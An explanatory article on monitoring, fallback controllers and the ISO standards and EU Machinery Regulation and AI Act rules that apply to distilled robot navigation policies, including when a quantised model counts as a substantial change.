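Another program can compare each observation with the training data and raise an alarm if the two differ too much. This may help when a camera is dirty or the robot meets an object unlike any in the simulator. But unfamiliar situations are often harmless, and even a low false alarm rate can stop the robot often. At ten observations a second, a detector with one false alarm per 10,000 observations stops the robot every 17 minutes on average.

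The detector also misses failures in familiar situations. The student that averages left and right in front of the pallet may have been trained on thousands of pallets. The 8-bit network froze at the stop line in a place its training data covered well.

Agia instead monitors robot-arm policies for inconsistent actions and lack of progress in the task. These monitors need no examples of failure. A frozen student would pass the consistency check, because it gives the same command every time, but should fail the progress check. A student that drives steadily towards a pallet may pass both until it is too late to stop, so these monitors can supplement a protective stop but not replace it.

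#### A fallback controller

When an alarm goes off, the robot needs a fallback, such as handing control to a conventional planner, waiting or calling a person. The fallback needs its own tests, especially for taking over at full speed close to an obstacle. If it uses the same map and position estimate as the policy, a fault in either one will affect the fallback too.

A conventional controller can also freeze. In *Teaching a Tree to Recover*, Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson (2026) simulated one that stops the robot when, for example, pallets form a U across its route. They added a supervisor that checks the robot every two seconds for problems such as standing still for several seconds or repeatedly reversing its turning direction without making progress. A decision tree then chooses whether the robot should continue, wait, turn along its route, rejoin its route, plan a new one or call a person.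 They distilled the tree from a language model, so the supervisor is a distilled policy too.

A run counted as correct if it ended at the goal or with a justified call for help. On 20 new layouts, the controller alone had no correct runs, hand-written rules had 18, and three separately trained trees, running without the language model, had 18, 19 and 18. On 100 further layouts, the trees had 96, 92 and 96 correct runs and the rules had 95. The trees therefore did about as well as rules written for these scenarios, and usually reached the goal sooner.

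Ceder and colleagues also tested whether each intervention was necessary by repeating the run in the simulator without it. If the robot then failed or arrived clearly later, they counted the intervention as necessary. Only 41 per cent of the interventions during training met this test. Without this check, the trees learned to wait behind every pedestrian, including people who never moved away, so the robot could time out when its route was blocked. Adding the check eliminated this rule after six training layouts.

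These results may overstate how well a real robot would perform. The supervisor used the simulator's true map to check whether an obstacle blocked the planned route, and replanning used a full map that already included the obstacle. A physical robot would have to detect the obstacle first. Repeating runs also requires a simulator in which people behave the same way each time.

### What standards and European law require

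ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, publishes separate safety standards for industrial trucks and service robots. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, and the current edition, ISO's *Industrial trucks* (2023), dates from June 2023. According to Motion and Mechatronics' *Updated Edition of ISO 3691-4 Published* (2023), it sets performance levels, which describe how reliably safety functions such as braking and detecting people must work. These levels do not describe how well the robot navigates.

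ISO's draft revision, *Industrial trucks* (2026), explicitly includes autonomous mobile robots in its scope. It was open for public comment until 9 September 2026 and is still a draft, so the 2023 edition remains the one to use.

ISO 13482 covers service robots outside industry and medicine, including physical contact between robots and people. ISO's *Robotics* describes the second edition as a final draft that is awaiting approval and will replace the 2014 edition. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contains no requirements for service robots in road traffic. A delivery robot could therefore meet that earlier draft's requirements without any evidence about whether it freezes on a road.

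Neither standard's stated scope specifically mentions learned navigation policies or models that change after testing. The developer of a distilled policy still has to decide how far earlier test results apply after a change.

#### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force. There is no transition period between the two, according to *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), a summary by the law firm Gowling WLG.

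The regulation requires an outside body to assess safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, and machines that contain such systems. Gowling WLG adds that the machine must stay within defined safety limits however its behaviour evolves. Its article also describes outside assessment as mandatory for any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions, which is broader than the regulation's wording. A student with fixed weights doesn't change during operation, so whether it counts as self-evolving is open to interpretation.

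It also matters whether the student performs a safety function. It may do so if the protective stop can't detect low obstacles and the robot depends on the student to avoid them. That would weaken a developer's argument that the student only chooses the route and the stop keeps people safe.

The EU's AI Act would have added further duties for AI safety components in machines, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to a part of the act under which few articles apply directly. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* quotes the lawmakers' reason for the move, to avoid overlap between the act and the Machinery Regulation. Social Europe objects that the Commission has until August 2028 to add AI safeguards to the Machinery Regulation, and that machinery has no equivalent rules until then. The objection is partly right, since it names duties on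 data and quality management, but Gowling WLG's summary shows that the Machinery Regulation already includes rules on cybersecurity and evolving machine-learning behaviour.

#### When the model changes after testing

The Machinery Regulation covers digital changes to a machine already in use. According to Euronorm's *The new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a change is "substantial" if it meets three conditions, and a substantial change requires new CE marking, the manufacturer's declaration that the machine conforms to EU rules.

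- Someone makes the change, physically or digitally, after the machine has entered use, and the original manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- The change creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- The risk is large enough to require new guards or safety devices that alter the existing safety circuit, or further measures for stability or mechanical strength.

These conditions do not cover a network that a manufacturer quantises after testing but before sale. The manufacturer must still show that the machine it sells is safe, and tests of the unquantised network are not sufficient evidence. An update the manufacturer planned from the start does not meet the first condition either, even if it replaces the whole policy. Software changes are also hard to avoid because, as Gowling WLG notes, manufacturers must provide security updates throughout a machine's expected lifetime.

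Suppose a warehouse operator replaces a 32-bit student with an 8-bit version to save power, which the manufacturer had not planned for, and the robot starts freezing in a fire exit. This change meets the first two conditions but may not meet the third, because the operator can remove the risk by restoring the old file instead of adding a safety device. The change might therefore not require new CE marking, even though none of the earlier closed-loop tests used the file now on the robot.
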